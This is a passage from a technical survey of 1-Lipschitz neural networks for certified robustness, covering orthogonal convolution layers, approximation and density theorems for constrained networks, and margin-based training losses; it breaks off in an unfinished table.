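The sign □ denotes combining the kernels of two convolutions into a single kernel that applies one after the other. BCOP gives every projection half the full rank to stay on one connected piece of the set of convolutions of this form. Doubling the number of channels lets this piece represent all the other convolutions of the same form, but requires four times as many parameters. Some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions still do not have this form.

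Trockman and Kolter instead use the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. A convolution with wrap-around borders acts on each wave separately, mixing its channels with a small complex matrix. A 32-by-32 image with 64 channels needs 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of one enormous matrix. The convolution is orthogonal exactly when all the small matrices are unitary, the complex counterpart of orthogonal. Any formula for orthogonal dense matrices can then be used for convolutions, but the resulting kernel may cover the whole image, and each layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse.

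The wrap-around connects opposite edges of the image. *LOT* (Xu, Li and Li, 2022) avoids this by adding a border of zeros before the convolution and removing it afterwards. Removing the border cannot increase the distance between two outputs, so the layer remains 1-Lipschitz, but it no longer preserves length exactly.

### Four formulas for orthogonal layers

The following formulas turn a freely trainable matrix V into an orthogonal one. The last column describes dense matrices.

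| Layer | Orthogonal matrix | What one layer can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with A = V − Vᵀ | Rotations without exact half-turns |
| Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) | exp(V − Vᵀ) | All rotations |
| Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) | (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)·V | All orthogonal matrices |
| Block reflector orthogonal (BRO) | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Reflections only |

Cayley and SOC layers both follow the rotation field Ax, where A = V − Vᵀ is skew-symmetric. SOC is the exact flow of this field over one unit of time, and the Cayley transform approximates that flow with the midpoint rule, up to a sign and a factor of two that training can absorb into the weights. Where the exact flow rotates a plane by an angle θ, the midpoint rule rotates it by 2·arctan(θ/2), which is always less than a half-turn. The eigenvalues of a Cayley layer can therefore come arbitrarily close to −1 but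 never equal it.

A flow starts from the identity and changes continuously, so it cannot produce a mirror image. Xu and colleagues count this as a weakness of SOC. It does not limit what a dense layer followed by MaxMin can compute, because swapping the two values in a pair turns a mirror image into a rotation and leaves MaxMin's output unchanged.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, obtain a skew-symmetric convolution L by subtracting from a kernel its transpose, which they form by flipping the kernel in both directions and exchanging input and output channels. They then compute the exponential as the series

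x + L∗x + L∗(L∗x)/2 + …,

where ∗ stands for convolution. The first two terms are the explicit Euler step, which always stretches a rotation. With k terms, the error is at most ‖L‖ᵏ/k!, or about 2.4 millionths for twelve terms and a norm of 1.8. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, warn that cutting off the series can break the 1-Lipschitz property. That is true in principle, but at this accuracy forty layers stretch distances by less than 0.01% in total, and a certificate can include that figure.

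Each term after the first needs another convolution for every image. SOC can still store a finished kernel, although Brau and colleagues write that these extra convolutions prevent it. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library for orthogonal layers, combines the terms into one larger kernel in advance. In practice the gain in speed is limited, because standard software is optimised for small kernels.

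LOT sets every singular value of V to one and keeps the singular vectors. Multiplying V by a constant has no effect, whereas a small V in SOC gives a layer close to the identity. Xu and colleagues compute the inverse square root by Newton's iteration. In exact arithmetic this changes the singular values by the same rule s(3 − s²)/2 as Björck's algorithm, so stopping early should lose only length preservation. But a singular value of 0.001 takes about twenty rounds to reach one, during which rounding errors can accumulate. Lai and colleagues found that the iteration lost orthogonality when the singular values of V differed widely, even in 64-bit precision, and that a common random initialisation was enough to cause this.

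To make deep networks trainable, Xu and colleagues also replace some layers f(x) with the average ½x + ½f(x). The average is still 1-Lipschitz, but if f rotates the difference between two inputs by 90 degrees, the average shrinks that difference to 71% of its length.

Lai and colleagues propose BRO, a layer that needs no iteration. If V has n columns, the layer reflects the n-dimensional space they span and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged, and the only matrix to invert is n by n. Rotating a plane by 30 degrees takes two reflections in a row, so a single BRO layer cannot do it. If the columns of V are orthonormal, its matrix becomes I − 2VVᵀ, which is the Jacobian of a CPL with W = Vᵀ and all units active. BRO applies this reflection to every input, while a CPL reflects only along the rows of W whose units are active.

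### Rescaling instead of orthogonalising

The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert replaces W by WD, where D is a diagonal matrix with the entries

Dᵢ = (Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The entries of WᵀW are the inner products of the columns of W. If the columns are orthogonal, D rescales each to length 1 and the layer preserves the length of its input. For example, orthogonal columns of lengths 3 and 1 both end up with length 1, whereas spectral normalisation would leave the second with length 1/3. If the columns are not orthogonal, D scales them to less than length 1. For two columns of length 1 with an inner product of 0.5, the singular values after rescaling are 1 and 0.58.

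*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* gives a short proof that WD has norm at most one. Let T be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/Dᵢ². In each row of T − WᵀW, the diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, this symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which implies the bound. The formula for D gives a valid bound at every training step, without waiting for an iteration to converge.

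The same paper uses such sums to choose the step sizes in its generalised CPL, x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b). The resulting SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), named after semidefinite programming, sets

Tᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ·qⱼ/qᵢ,

where the qᵢ are positive trainable numbers that shift step size from one unit to another. Suppose WWᵀ has rows (9, 1) and (1, 1). With equal qᵢ, the entries of T are 10 and 2. If q₂ is twice q₁, they are 11 and 1.5, so the first unit takes a slightly shorter step and the second a longer one. According to Hu and colleagues, AOL, CPL and SLL layers may start far from orthogonal but are nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

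The sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester has no residual path. Brau and colleagues give it in the simplified form Aᵀσ(Bx + b), where an extended Cayley transform produces A and B together so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) explains this transform step by step for rectangular matrices. With ReLU, the output of this simplified layer can be doubled and the layer will still be 1-Lipschitz. According to *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, a ReLU layer Gσ(Bx + b) is 1-Lipschitz if 4I − GᵀG − 4BBᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, and this matrix is zero when G = 2Aᵀ.

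Constraining the two matrices jointly gives more freedom than limiting each norm separately. For example, if A = diag(0.9, 0.44) and B = diag(0.44, 0.9), the product of the norms of 2Aᵀ and B is 1.62, but the layer 2Aᵀσ(Bx + b) has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.79.

### Attention and the LipNeXt design

For each position, the attention layer in a transformer computes a weighted average of the values at all positions. The weights depend on products of the inputs, which makes the layer's slope unbounded. For example, suppose three positions have the values 0, R and −R, and all weight matrices are 1. The output at the first position is then 0. If the input there changes from 0 to a small ε, the average shifts towards R, and the output changes by about (2R² + 1)/3 times ε. This factor is 67 for R = 10 and about 6,667 for R = 100.

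Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs are bounded, but the constant can be very large. Replacing the dot products with negative squared distances makes the constant finite for unbounded inputs too, although Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound gets worse for longer sequences.

LipNeXt combines information from different positions without attention or ordinary convolutions. An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at each pixel. A shift S then moves some channels one pixel left, right, up or down and leaves the others in place, and Rᵀ reverses the mixing. With a second orthogonal matrix M, the whole block is

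σ(M·RᵀS(R(x + p)) + b).

The vector p encodes the position of each pixel, because wrap-around shifts alone do not show where the border is. The activation σ takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Every part of the block preserves length except σ, which still preserves the length of gradients. Although Hu and colleagues call the design convolution-free, RᵀSR is an orthogonal convolution. Like a BCOP step, it splits the channel values into perpendicular parts and moves each part as a whole.

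The trainable matrices R and M are already orthogonal, so the layer needs no formula to convert a free matrix V into an orthogonal one. The optimiser keeps R and M orthogonal by multiplying the current matrix X by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix derived from the gradient. The printed algorithm exponentiates the projected gradient without first left-multiplying it by Xᵀ, but the paper's update formula requires a skew-symmetric exponent, and the projected gradient is only skew-symmetric after that multiplication.

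Because each update is small, a few terms of the exponential series are enough. If the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, the program uses only I + Δ + Δ²/2. This approximation stretches distances by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of their length per update, or 0.2% after 10,000 updates, not counting rounding errors. After each epoch, the program uses a singular value decomposition to reset all singular values to one.

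## What 1-Lipschitz networks can and cannot represent

All the layers described so far keep distances from growing, but this alone does not determine which functions a network of such layers can compute. Three things can limit the network's expressive power. The bound rules out every function with a slope above one. The architecture may miss some of the functions that the bound allows. An architecture that can approximate all of them may still need more units or layers than is practical. People often complain that 1-Lipschitz networks are not expressive enough, but they rarely distinguish between these limits.

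### What the bound costs a classifier

In regression, the 1-Lipschitz constraint clearly limits which functions a network can represent. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function 10x rises by 20, while a 1-Lipschitz function rises by at most 2, so any 1-Lipschitz network approximating it has an error of at least 9 somewhere on the interval.

A classifier's predictions depend only on the order of its scores. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that every ordinary network g has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and that g/L is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions. Constraining networks to be 1-Lipschitz therefore does not exclude any decision rule that a network can compute. But rescaling does not enlarge the certified radii, so this argument does not show that a 1-Lipschitz classifier can have useful margins.

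A direct construction does. Suppose two classes occupy closed, bounded sets P and Q with no point in common, and let

f(x) = ½·(dist(x, Q) − dist(x, P)),

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of the set. Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so f is 1-Lipschitz. It is positive on P and negative on Q, however intricate the two sets are. At a point of P, its value is half the distance to the other class.

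Béthune and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which f also has slope one almost everywhere. Their main example is the signed distance function, which gives the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce this function for a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners at many scales. Another of their networks reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so this result shows that the network can fit a training set but doesn't measure accuracy on new images.

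If the sign of a single 1-Lipschitz score f decides the class, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| can change the prediction. When f is the signed distance function, |f(x)| is the distance from x to the decision boundary, so no valid certificate can be larger. Brau and colleagues note that a score that rises more slowly than the distance gives a certificate smaller than the distance to the boundary.

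The construction extends to any number of classes. Each class's score is the signed distance to the boundary of its region. If x lies in one region at distance r from the nearest other region, that region's class has score r and the highest other score is −r, so the margin is 2r. Each score is 1-Lipschitz, but the vector of scores need not be, so the certified radius is half the margin, again exactly r.

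### Why accuracy falls when margins have to be large

If a 1-Lipschitz function f correctly classifies two points x and y with opposite labels, then f(x) and f(y) have opposite signs, so |f(x)| + |f(y)| = |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ D, where D is the distance between the points. Since |f(x)| is the certified radius at x, every training image can have a certified radius of m only if all images with different labels are at least 2m apart.

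When the demanded margin exceeds this limit, training may accept a higher loss on some points to lower it on others. Suppose there are nine negative examples at 0 and one positive example at 0.2 on the real line. The hinge loss adds max(0, m − y·f(x)) for each example, where y is +1 or −1 and m is the demanded margin. For m = 0.1, a 1-Lipschitz function with f(0) = −0.1 and f(0.2) = 0.1 classifies every example correctly with zero loss. For m = 1, the loss is lowest when f(0) = −1. The Lipschitz constraint then limits f(0.2) to at most −0.8, so the classifier gets the positive example wrong, even though the earlier function classifies it correctly.

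The usual cross-entropy loss has a similar effect. It multiplies the score by a number called the temperature, normally 1, and converts the result into a probability. A score of 0.14 becomes a probability of only 0.535, and in this range the loss is almost a straight line. Improving the score of an already correct example therefore reduces the loss nearly as much as improving the score of a wrong one by the same amount. Béthune and colleagues show that, as the temperature approaches zero, the function that minimises the loss is the one that maximises the average of y·f(x), and that its error rate can be arbitrarily close to 50% even if the classes do not overlap. Raising the temperature gives accuracy more weight. With a suitable setting, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

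Béthune and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks partly to the loss, and not to the class of 1-Lipschitz functions. The constructions above support this conclusion when the boundary is known, but they do not show that training will find a boundary that is also correct for new images, or that a particular architecture can represent the required function.

### A test for approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

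Anil and colleagues adapted a classical theorem of analysis into a test of architectures with one output. Let X be a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let 𝒜 be a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on X. According to their restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem, 𝒜 is dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions on X if it meets two conditions:

- 𝒜 is a lattice, which means that the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two functions in 𝒜 also belong to 𝒜.
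- For any two different points x and y, and any numbers a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some function in 𝒜 has the value a at x and b at y.

Here, density means that for every 1-Lipschitz function f and every ε > 0, some member of 𝒜 is within ε of f on all of X. To see why the conditions suffice, fix a point x. For every y, 𝒜 contains a function that agrees with f at both x and y, and by continuity this function is above f − ε near y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover X. The maximum of the corresponding functions is above f − ε everywhere and still equals f at x, so it is below f + ε near x. Each choice of x gives such a maximum, and the minimum of finitely many of them is within ε of f everywhere.

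The second condition is easy to meet. A function that changes at a constant rate along the line from x to y can take both values with a slope of at most one. Forming maxima and minima without losing the Lipschitz bound is harder.

With groups of size two, GroupSort outputs the maximum and minimum of each pair. A network can therefore compute the maximum of f and g by running their networks side by side and sorting the two outputs. Anil and colleagues require each row of the first weight matrix to have length at most one, and the absolute values in each row of the later matrices to sum to at most one. Every unit is then a 1-Lipschitz function of the original input, and the theorem applies.

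The proof does not use the spectral norm because it places networks side by side, and stacking two matrices of spectral norm one that are applied to the same input can produce a matrix of norm √2. The theorem therefore does not cover the orthogonal layers that practitioners usually combine with GroupSort. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral norms of at most one are also dense, although in experiments they found no function that these networks could not approximate.

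### The absolute value

ReLU networks cannot approximate even |x| arbitrarily well between −1 and 1 if the product of the layers' largest absolute row sums is at most one, as González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) recall in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*.

When each row sum is at most one, a ReLU network of any width or depth must differ from |x| by at least ¼ at one or more of the points −1, 0 and 1. For any unit, let p be the change in its value when the input moves from 0 to 1, and q the change when the input moves from 0 to −1. The input itself has p = 1 and q = −1. In every unit, p, q and p + q all lie between −1 and 1, because weighted sums with such rows preserve these limits, and so does ReLU, which only moves p and q towards zero. But |x| has p + q = 2, so the network's p + q is too small by at least 1. Since p + q = f(1) + f(−1) −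 2f(0), at least one of these three values must be wrong by ¼ or more.

The result is different if the limit applies to spectral norms. By a theorem of Anil and colleagues, a ReLU network under this limit must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, so it cannot represent |x| exactly, but a deep one can come close. If the interval from −1 to 1 is laid out as a straight segment in the plane, one layer with a rotation and suitable biases can bend it at 0 by an angle θ, which shortens one half by the factor cos θ. After n layers with θ = 180°/n, the two halves overlap, and the network returns x for positive x and cosⁿ(180°/n)·|x| for negative x. The factor cosⁿ(180°/n) is 0.61 for 10 layers, 0.91 for 50 and 0.99 for 500.

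A single residual layer gives the exact answer:

x + 2·ReLU(−x) = |x|.

This is the convex potential layer with W = −1 and no bias.

No flow on the real line can represent |x|. Trajectories of a one-dimensional equation cannot cross, so a flow preserves the order of its starting points, while |x| reverses the order of the negative numbers. Any order-preserving function f has f(−1) ≤ f(0), but |x| falls from 1 to 0 between these points, so f has an error of at least ½ at one of them. The Euler step x + h·ReLU(−x) reverses the order of the negative numbers only when h > 1, so its extra expressive power comes from taking a step too long to follow the flow.

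In the plane, non-expansive flows can approximate |x| by bending the embedded input line, as the ReLU network does. A long flow down a potential with one ReLU unit almost projects half of the plane onto its boundary, which rotates and shortens one half of the input line. Many such flows in sequence are therefore needed to approximate what one large Euler step computes exactly.

### Density of residual networks with free width and depth

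*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb) uses these long steps to prove density for residual networks. The networks first apply a lifting map Qx + q, which turns the d input values into h hidden values. Then come L residual layers of the form

x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2,

where σ is ReLU. The output is the inner product of the last hidden vector with a vector v of length one. Among all these networks, the theorem considers those that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole. If h and L can be as large as necessary, they are dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions with one output on any closed and bounded set.

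The central step is MaxMin, which a convex potential layer with one hidden unit can compute. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and τ = 2, the layer outputs the larger of its two inputs first and the smaller second.

To form the maximum of two networks f and g, the proof runs them in parallel using block-diagonal weight matrices, padding the shallower one with identity layers. The next layer projects the hidden values of f onto f's output vector v₁ and those of g onto g's output vector v₂. This projection is a permitted residual layer because every symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 has the required form. The hidden vector now consists of f(x)·v₁ and g(x)·v₂, and one more layer with W = (−v₁ᵀ, v₂ᵀ)/√2 replaces f and g with their maximum and minimum.

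Block-diagonal matrices avoid the stacking problem in the residual layers, since their norm is the larger of the two blocks' norms. The problem still occurs in the lifting map, where both networks take the same input, so the theorem sets no explicit limit on the norm of Q.

A second proof in the paper is more concrete. A piecewise affine function consists of flat pieces joined without jumps, and every such function is a maximum of minima of affine functions. For example,

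||x| − 1| = max(−x − 1, min(x + 1, −x + 1), x − 1).

The lifting map computes the four affine functions. One layer takes the minimum of the middle two, and two more layers take the maximum of the three remaining values. In this way, the networks represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise affine function exactly. Such functions can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on a bounded set, so this again shows that the networks are dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions.

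In this example, the lifting map multiplies distances by 2, although the finished function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With n affine functions of slope one, the factor can reach √n. A certificate based on the product of the layers' norms would have to include this factor, so with 100 such functions the certified radii could be ten times too small. However, the two residual layers x + 2σ(−x) and x + 2σ(1 − x), followed by subtracting 1, represent ||x| − 1| without lifting. Nobody has proved that a lift of norm one is enough for every 1-Lipschitz function.

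The theorem does not cover the architectures that Meunier and colleagues and Sherry and colleagues use in practice, because they limit the norm of their lifting maps. The paper suggests leaving the lift free and penalising gradients longer than one at sampled inputs. This may help training, but the penalty alone gives no certificate, because the gradient could still be longer than one between the samples.

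### A fixed width of d + 3

The paper's second theorem puts explicit limits on every layer and fixes the hidden width at d + 3, where d is the number of input values, so only the depth has to grow. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the hidden width is 3,075.

The network saves width by keeping a copy of the input and computing affine functions when it needs them. Two of the three extra entries hold values to compare, and the third holds an intermediate result. To find a minimum of several affine functions, the network repeats these steps:

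1. An affine map computes the next function from the stored input and writes it beside the smallest value found so far.
2. A residual layer sorts the two values.
3. The next affine map keeps the smaller one and overwrites the other.

After computing each group's minimum, the network compares it with the largest minimum so far and stores the larger in the third entry. After the last group, this entry holds the required maximum of minima.

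The affine maps between the residual layers need not be 1-Lipschitz. At the start of a new group, the affine map outputs the stored input and two new affine functions of it. If both functions have slope one in the same direction, a change to the input in that direction becomes √3 times as long. Multiplying the norms of ten such maps gives an upper bound of 243 on the Lipschitz constant of their composition.

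The whole network is nevertheless 1-Lipschitz, although the product bound does not show this. The three extra entries and the stored input form four blocks, and each block is a 1-Lipschitz function of the original input. The affine maps preserve this property because the norms of the matrices feeding into each output block add up to at most one. Sorting two 1-Lipschitz values also preserves it. The absolute values of the entries of the final vector v add up to at most one, so the output is 1-Lipschitz too. The designer can check these conditions layer by layer without estimating the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

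In exchange, the residual layers are more restricted. They sort the first two entries, leave the third unchanged, and may apply an ordinary gradient step only within the remaining block. The proof sets that step to the identity to preserve the stored input. The theorem therefore shows that sorting layers with suitable affine maps are dense, but it gives no evidence that the architecture's general convex potential layers contribute to this.

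### Several outputs

Both density theorems are about functions with one output, whereas a classifier for ten classes has ten. For several outputs, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* proves a lemma that networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely, but those networks need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves. A close approximation can still have a steep slope. For example, 0.01·sin(1000x) is never more than 0.01 away from zero, but its slope reaches 10.

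Classification can avoid this gap by using a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class and taking half the margin as the certified radius. If each network is within ε of the signed distance function for its class, the certified radius at a point is at least its true distance to the boundary minus ε. The theorems for one output are therefore enough to show that near-perfect certificates are possible for any fixed set of decision regions. Most published classifiers instead use one network with shared layers, and the theorems do not settle whether such a network, with a joint Lipschitz constant of one, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz list of scores.

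### Decomposing a vector field

Celledoni and colleagues prove that if a function can be approximated by a chain of flows whose velocity fields need only be differentiable, then the flows in the chain can be replaced by flows of gradient fields and sphere-preserving fields. This covers all smooth invertible maps with a smooth inverse. It also covers all continuous functions from a space to itself if the error is averaged over the inputs instead of measured by its largest value.

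The proof uses the Presnov decomposition, which splits each differentiable field f into

f(z) = ∇U(z) + X(z), with ⟨z, X(z)⟩ = 0 for all z.

The velocity X(z) is always perpendicular to z, so each point moving along X keeps its distance from the origin. To follow f for a short time h, one follows ∇U for h/2, X for h, and ∇U for h/2 again. Each round has an error of order h³, so the total error over the chain is negligible if the rounds are short enough.

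Celledoni and colleagues then put the gradient part into the form of their network layers by approximating U with a one-hidden-layer network, whose gradient is Aᵀ·diag(α)·σ(Az + b). Units with positive entries in α push points apart, and those with negative entries pull them together. The resulting chain of expansive, contractive and sphere-preserving flows can approximate F as closely as desired.

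This theorem does not bound the Lipschitz constant of F or of the approximating chain. The sphere-preserving part alone can stretch distances, because points that circle the origin at different speeds can move far apart. The balance between expansive and contractive steps would have to compensate for this stretching too.

The decomposition can also violate the balance condition even when the overall map doesn't stretch distances. If the chain follows an expansive field and then the same field with the opposite sign for the same time, every point returns to its starting place, so the map is 1-Lipschitz. But with orthogonal weights and the activation slopes between 0.5 and 1 that Celledoni and colleagues use, their condition requires the contractive phase to last twice as long as the expansive one. Proving density for balanced networks would require controlling the rates of expansion and contraction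 throughout the approximation, which the proof doesn't do.

### Neural differential equations with bounded flows

*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* examines networks of the form A₂φ(A₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is the flow of a field σ(Au + b) over one unit of time. Without constraints, these networks can approximate every continuous function on a bounded set. In one special case, each hidden value evolves separately under the same equation, so the flow acts like an ordinary activation function. A classical theorem guarantees this approximation property for any activation function that is not a polynomial.

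The paper then considers limiting the flow's Lipschitz constant and fixing the norms of the outer matrices A₁ and A₂. Under either constraint alone, the networks remain dense because the unconstrained part can compensate. Under both, the product of the three Lipschitz constants is bounded, so the network cannot approximate steeper functions, such as 10x when the bound is 5. This loss comes from the Lipschitz bound itself. The result leaves open whether the constrained networks can approximate all functions within the bound.

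The paper also estimates what happens when one corrects a trained network to make its flow less expansive. If the original is within ε of the target and the correction changes A by Δ, the error of the corrected network is at most

C·‖Δ‖·(e^δ − 1)/δ + ε,

where δ is the new one-sided Lipschitz bound and C is the largest length of the hidden vector along the original trajectories. For a non-expansive flow, with δ = 0, the fraction becomes 1. The estimate describes one particular way of constraining a network. Retraining the other weights afterwards can reduce the error, so it is not a limit on the best constrained network.

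On images of handwritten digits, retrained networks of this kind classified 97.7% correctly with δ = 2, 96.8% with δ = 0 and 90.3% with δ = −2. A smaller Lipschitz constant should not by itself reduce a classifier's accuracy, since the classifier can rescale its scores. The drop probably comes from the architecture, specifically the activation function, rather than from the Lipschitz bound. If the activation's slopes range from 0.1 to 1, as in the paper's example, guaranteeing a rate of −2 at the smallest slope requires a rate of −20 or lower where all slopes are 1. At a rate of −20, distances shrink by a factor of about 500 million, and standard 32-bit arithmetic can hardly resolve the differences that remain.

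### The price of finite size

Some 1-Lipschitz functions require a very large network, whatever its architecture. For example, a q-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 can be divided into smaller cubes with sides of length 4ε, each containing a cone of slope one and height 2ε that points either up or down. Every choice of directions gives a 1-Lipschitz function. An approximation with error below ε must get the direction of every cone right, which takes at least one bit per small cube. For ε = 0.05, that is 25 bits in two dimensions and 5^3,072 bits for a small colour image. No network could store this much, so the density theorems do not guarantee that a network of practical size can approximate an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function of images. Useful classifiers must rely on the much simpler structure of real images.

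González-Sanz and colleagues show that smoothness reduces the cost, and that GroupSort networks can benefit from it while keeping their Lipschitz constant bounded. Let α measure the smoothness of the target, roughly the number of derivatives that stay within a fixed limit. For α of at least 1, an error of ε requires a number of weights on the order of

ε^(−q/α).

With two inputs, halving the error takes four times as many weights for α = 1 and twice as many for α = 2. For α above 1, this rate is provably optimal up to logarithmic factors among network families of comparable complexity. The Lipschitz bound does not grow as the error shrinks, but it may be larger than the target's own constant, so the result is not quite a rate for approximating 1-Lipschitz functions by 1-Lipschitz networks.

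For the residual networks, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* gives the sizes of its constructions but no comparable rate. Writing a piecewise affine function with n regions as a maximum of minima may need up to n² affine functions, so the depth of the network of width d + 3 can grow like n². If the width is not restricted, one layer can sort many separate pairs at once, because the corresponding rows of W are orthogonal. Finding the largest of 1,024 values then takes 10 layers, compared with 1,023 in the paper's one-at-a-time construction.

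Depth matters more for 1-Lipschitz networks than for unconstrained ones, where one hidden layer is enough to approximate every continuous function. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the first density proof for GroupSort needs arbitrarily many layers. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) examines network size, starting with piecewise linear functions. It cites the result that unconstrained ReLU networks can represent all such functions of d inputs with a depth of at most log₂(d + 1), rounded up. This bound is 12 for a small colour image, but the result places no limit on the weights.

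Anil and colleagues measured the effect of depth by training networks with spectral norm at most one to reproduce a cone with slope one. A perfect result scores 1 in the table.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

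MaxMin and full sorting can represent the same functions if depth is unlimited, so the difference between their rows comes from efficiency and training. At depth 3 with 512 inputs, MaxMin reached only 72% of the possible value, a shortfall that a density theorem would not have predicted.

### What expansive steps can add

For functions with one output, adding expansive steps does not let networks of unlimited size approximate any more functions. Non-expansive residual layers with a free lifting map can already approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well, and any balanced network with expansive steps is still 1-Lipschitz as a whole.

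In the layers of Celledoni and colleagues, part of the expansion only offsets contraction from the activation function. For a = 0.5, the leaky activation function equals ½s + ½·ReLU(s). With orthogonal weights, the contractive field is therefore a uniform contraction at rate ½ plus the non-expansive field of a ReLU potential. A uniform expansion cancels the contraction and leaves the ReLU field, which was available without any expansive step.

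Balanced networks can be just as expressive. With the sharper step-size limit, a contractive step and an expansive step can together fold space along a plane while preserving distances on each side. On a bounded set, two such pairs can compute the maximum and minimum of two values, so the density proof for piecewise affine functions also applies, again with a free lifting map. The condition published by Celledoni and colleagues rules out steps this long, and networks that satisfy it have not been proved dense.

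Stretching can reduce the width needed for approximation. In the fixed-width theorem, affine maps that may increase distances allow a width of d + 3, whereas the first theorem's construction needs one hidden value for every affine function. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* notes that without these maps the family might no longer be dense at fixed width, and connects them to the expansive steps of Celledoni and colleagues. However, limits on each block compensate for stretching by the affine maps, while contraction elsewhere compensates for the expansive steps. No theorem yet shows that balanced expansive and contractive steps can approximate some function with fewer layers or units than non-expansive steps, and the small advantage in the planar experiment is too weak to establish this. Expansive steps might still enlarge the function class itself for several outputs with a joint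 Lipschitz bound, or for lifting maps of norm one.

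## Training for large margins and keeping certificates valid

Even if a 1-Lipschitz classifier with large margins exists, training may not find it. The network's certified radius at an image is its margin there divided by √2, so if the correct class leads by a tiny amount, the certificate is valid but covers only very small perturbations. The loss function determines whether training then widens the margin.

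Take cross-entropy with two classes, and suppose the network divides its scores by a temperature t before converting them into probabilities. (Béthune and colleagues multiply by their temperature, so a high value there corresponds to a low t here.) An image with margin M adds log(1 + e^(−M/t)) to the loss, and its influence on the weights is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(M/t)).

A 1-Lipschitz network produces small scores, so a designer may choose a small temperature t to get confident probabilities. With t = 0.01, an image with a margin of 0.05 has less than 1% of the influence on training that a badly misclassified image has, so training hardly increases its margin and its certified radius stays near 0.035. With t = 1, the same image has 49% of that influence, and an image with a margin of 0.5 has 38%.

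Whether cross-entropy increases the margins of Lipschitz networks depends on the temperature, so the earlier claim that it fails to, which Lai and colleagues cite, is too general. In their comparison on CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy and 0.284 with the best alternative.

### Losses with a target margin

The hinge loss sets a target margin μ directly. Its multi-class form adds up

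max(0, μ − F_y + F_k)

over all wrong classes k, where F_k is the score of class k and y is the correct class. A wrong class stops contributing once its score is at least μ below the correct one. To certify a radius ε, a 1-Lipschitz network needs μ = √2·ε.

Sherry and colleagues used μ = 0.1, which corresponds to a radius of 0.071, half the commonly tested perturbation size of 36/255. Validation accuracy was almost the same for all five values they tried, from 0.1 to 1, but they ran this test on an unconstrained network, which can reach any target margin by scaling up its scores. The choice of μ matters more for a 1-Lipschitz network. Their printed formula subtracts F_k instead of adding it, which must be a misprint, because a network could reach zero loss under that formula by giving every class the same high score. Meunier and colleagues set the margin parameter of their loss to 0.7. If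 this parameter applies to the difference between two scores, it corresponds to a radius of about 0.49, slightly above the largest radius they report.

Prach and Lampert, who designed the almost-orthogonal layer, use a smoother loss. In the form given by Brau and colleagues, it subtracts an offset m from the score of the correct class, divides all scores by t, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. For two classes this gives

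t·log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

As t approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss max(0, m − M). With a large t, as with a low temperature in Béthune and colleagues' work, training maximises the average margin, even if some images do worse as a result. A typical offset is m = √2·L·ε.

A small example shows what the two settings do. Suppose three training images of class A lie at the same point, and one image of class B lies 0.4 away. A single 1-Lipschitz score f decides the class by its sign, so |f| is the certified radius, and the margin M is −f for class A and f for class B. The loss is lowest when f rises as steeply as allowed, from −a at the three images to 0.4 − a at the fourth. The best a minimises

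3t·log(1 + e^((m − a)/t)) + t·log(1 + e^((m − 0.4 + a)/t)).

| Offset m | Temperature t | Radius of the three images | Fourth image |
|---|---|---|---|
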